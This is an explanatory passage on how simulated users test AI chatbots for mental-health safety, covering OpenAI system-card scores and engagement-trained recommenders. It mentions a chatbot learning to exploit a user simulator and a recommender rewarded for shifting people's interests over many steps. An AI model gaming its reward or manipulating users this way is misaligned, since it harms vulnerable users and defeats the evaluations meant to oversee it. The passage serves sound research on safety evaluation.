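Clinicians have mostly checked whether simulated users seem realistic, not whether they change realistically. For *Lost in Delusion*, two raters with clinical training labelled a sample of user messages. Their labels agreed well with the intended level of distress (a kappa of 0.81) and moderately with whether the user was meant to be delusional (0.57). This confirms that the simulator largely followed its instructions, but the instructions might describe an unrealistic progression.

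The SimAI interviews lasted 15 minutes each, long enough to judge whether a patient was believable but too short to see how they would change over weeks. Li and colleagues say that their simulator needs further checks against long-term data from real people.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Simulations* that most safety tests of AI for mental health use small simulated datasets whose relationship to real users' language is unknown. Most of the researchers work at Slingshot AI, which has a commercial interest in such tests, but their criticism applies to all the simulations described here.

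### How OpenAI tests its models

OpenAI's safety tests now include simulated users who react to the model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance in which simulated users try to draw out unsafe replies. OpenAI defined emotional reliance in 2025 as unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The mental health category covers OpenAI's policies for users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

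The score is the percentage of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies:

| Category | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.5% | 82.0% | 99.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.5% | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 86.8% | 85.6% |

OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than GPT-5.5 on mental health but slightly worse on self-harm, where both scored well below GPT-5.4 Thinking.

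Even when a high percentage of replies are safe, many long conversations can contain a violation. If every conversation had 20 replies, and each reply had an independent 95.3 per cent chance of complying, only 38 per cent of conversations would contain no violations. Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real share with no violations is likely to be higher.

The score covers the model's messages, not the user's condition. The simulated user can change in response to the model, but a conversation of acceptable replies would pass even if the user ended it more dependent than before. OpenAI could use the same simulations to measure influence if it also scored how the user had changed.

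OpenAI also runs a test that takes past ChatGPT conversations, replaces the final reply with one from the new model and grades the result. The test predicted that the share of replies breaking the mental health policy would fall from about 0.03 per cent with GPT-5.5 to 0.02 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The histories are real, but the user never answers the new reply, so this is still a single-response test.

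Simulated results can also differ from results in actual use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reports that the share of safe messages about emotional reliance fell from 99.5 per cent with the previous instant model to 96.3 per cent with the new one. The drop was not statistically significant, and the company saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users. It said it would investigate the disparities.

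The same document describes OpenAI's work on risks that emerge gradually. The company had improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise subtle warning signs across long, high-stakes conversations and trained it to respond safely in acute situations. By July, it also had automated systems that looked across conversations for unsafe patterns that would not be visible in any single moment. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the risk came from the wider context rather than an explicit request.

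### Simulations for training and for testing

Most of these simulated users serve only to test models:

| Simulation | What determines the user's condition | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Mostly traits fixed in advance | Training a chatbot on the user's approval |
| Au Yeung and colleagues | A written script | Testing |
| Aquilina and colleagues | A schedule, though the wording reacts | Testing |
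| Shimgekar and colleagues | Five old posts and the conversation | Testing |
| SimAI, by Li and colleagues | A psychological network and the conversation | Testing, with possible use in training clinicians |
| OpenAI | The conversation | Testing, with any use in training not stated |

OpenAI credits its simulations with helping improve safety, but does not specify in its system cards whether it used them as training data, as a source of reward or only to find problems. Aquilina and colleagues suggest fine-tuning chatbots on conversations from their study. Li and colleagues propose using simulated users to develop reward models that reflect people's long-term needs, but warn that a chatbot could learn to exploit the simulator instead. Neither group has yet trained a chatbot this way.

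Developers can already train on simulated users whose interests depend on their history, but the reward is engagement. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator built from anonymised records of a short-video platform. It uses up to 150 of a person's past reactions to predict how they would respond to a new item, including whether they would like it, share it or comment.

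The researchers then trained a small recommender system with 1.7 billion parameters. For each history, the recommender proposed several items, the simulator predicted how the person would rate each one, and training favoured the items with the highest predicted ratings. The trained recommender matched or beat much larger language models at picking the items people preferred.

This training has a one-step horizon, so it does not reward the recommender for changing anyone's interests. But the simulator can also add each item and predicted reaction to the history and continue from there, so a developer could use it to reward total engagement over many steps. That could create an incentive to change people's interests, as in the examples by Carroll and colleagues.
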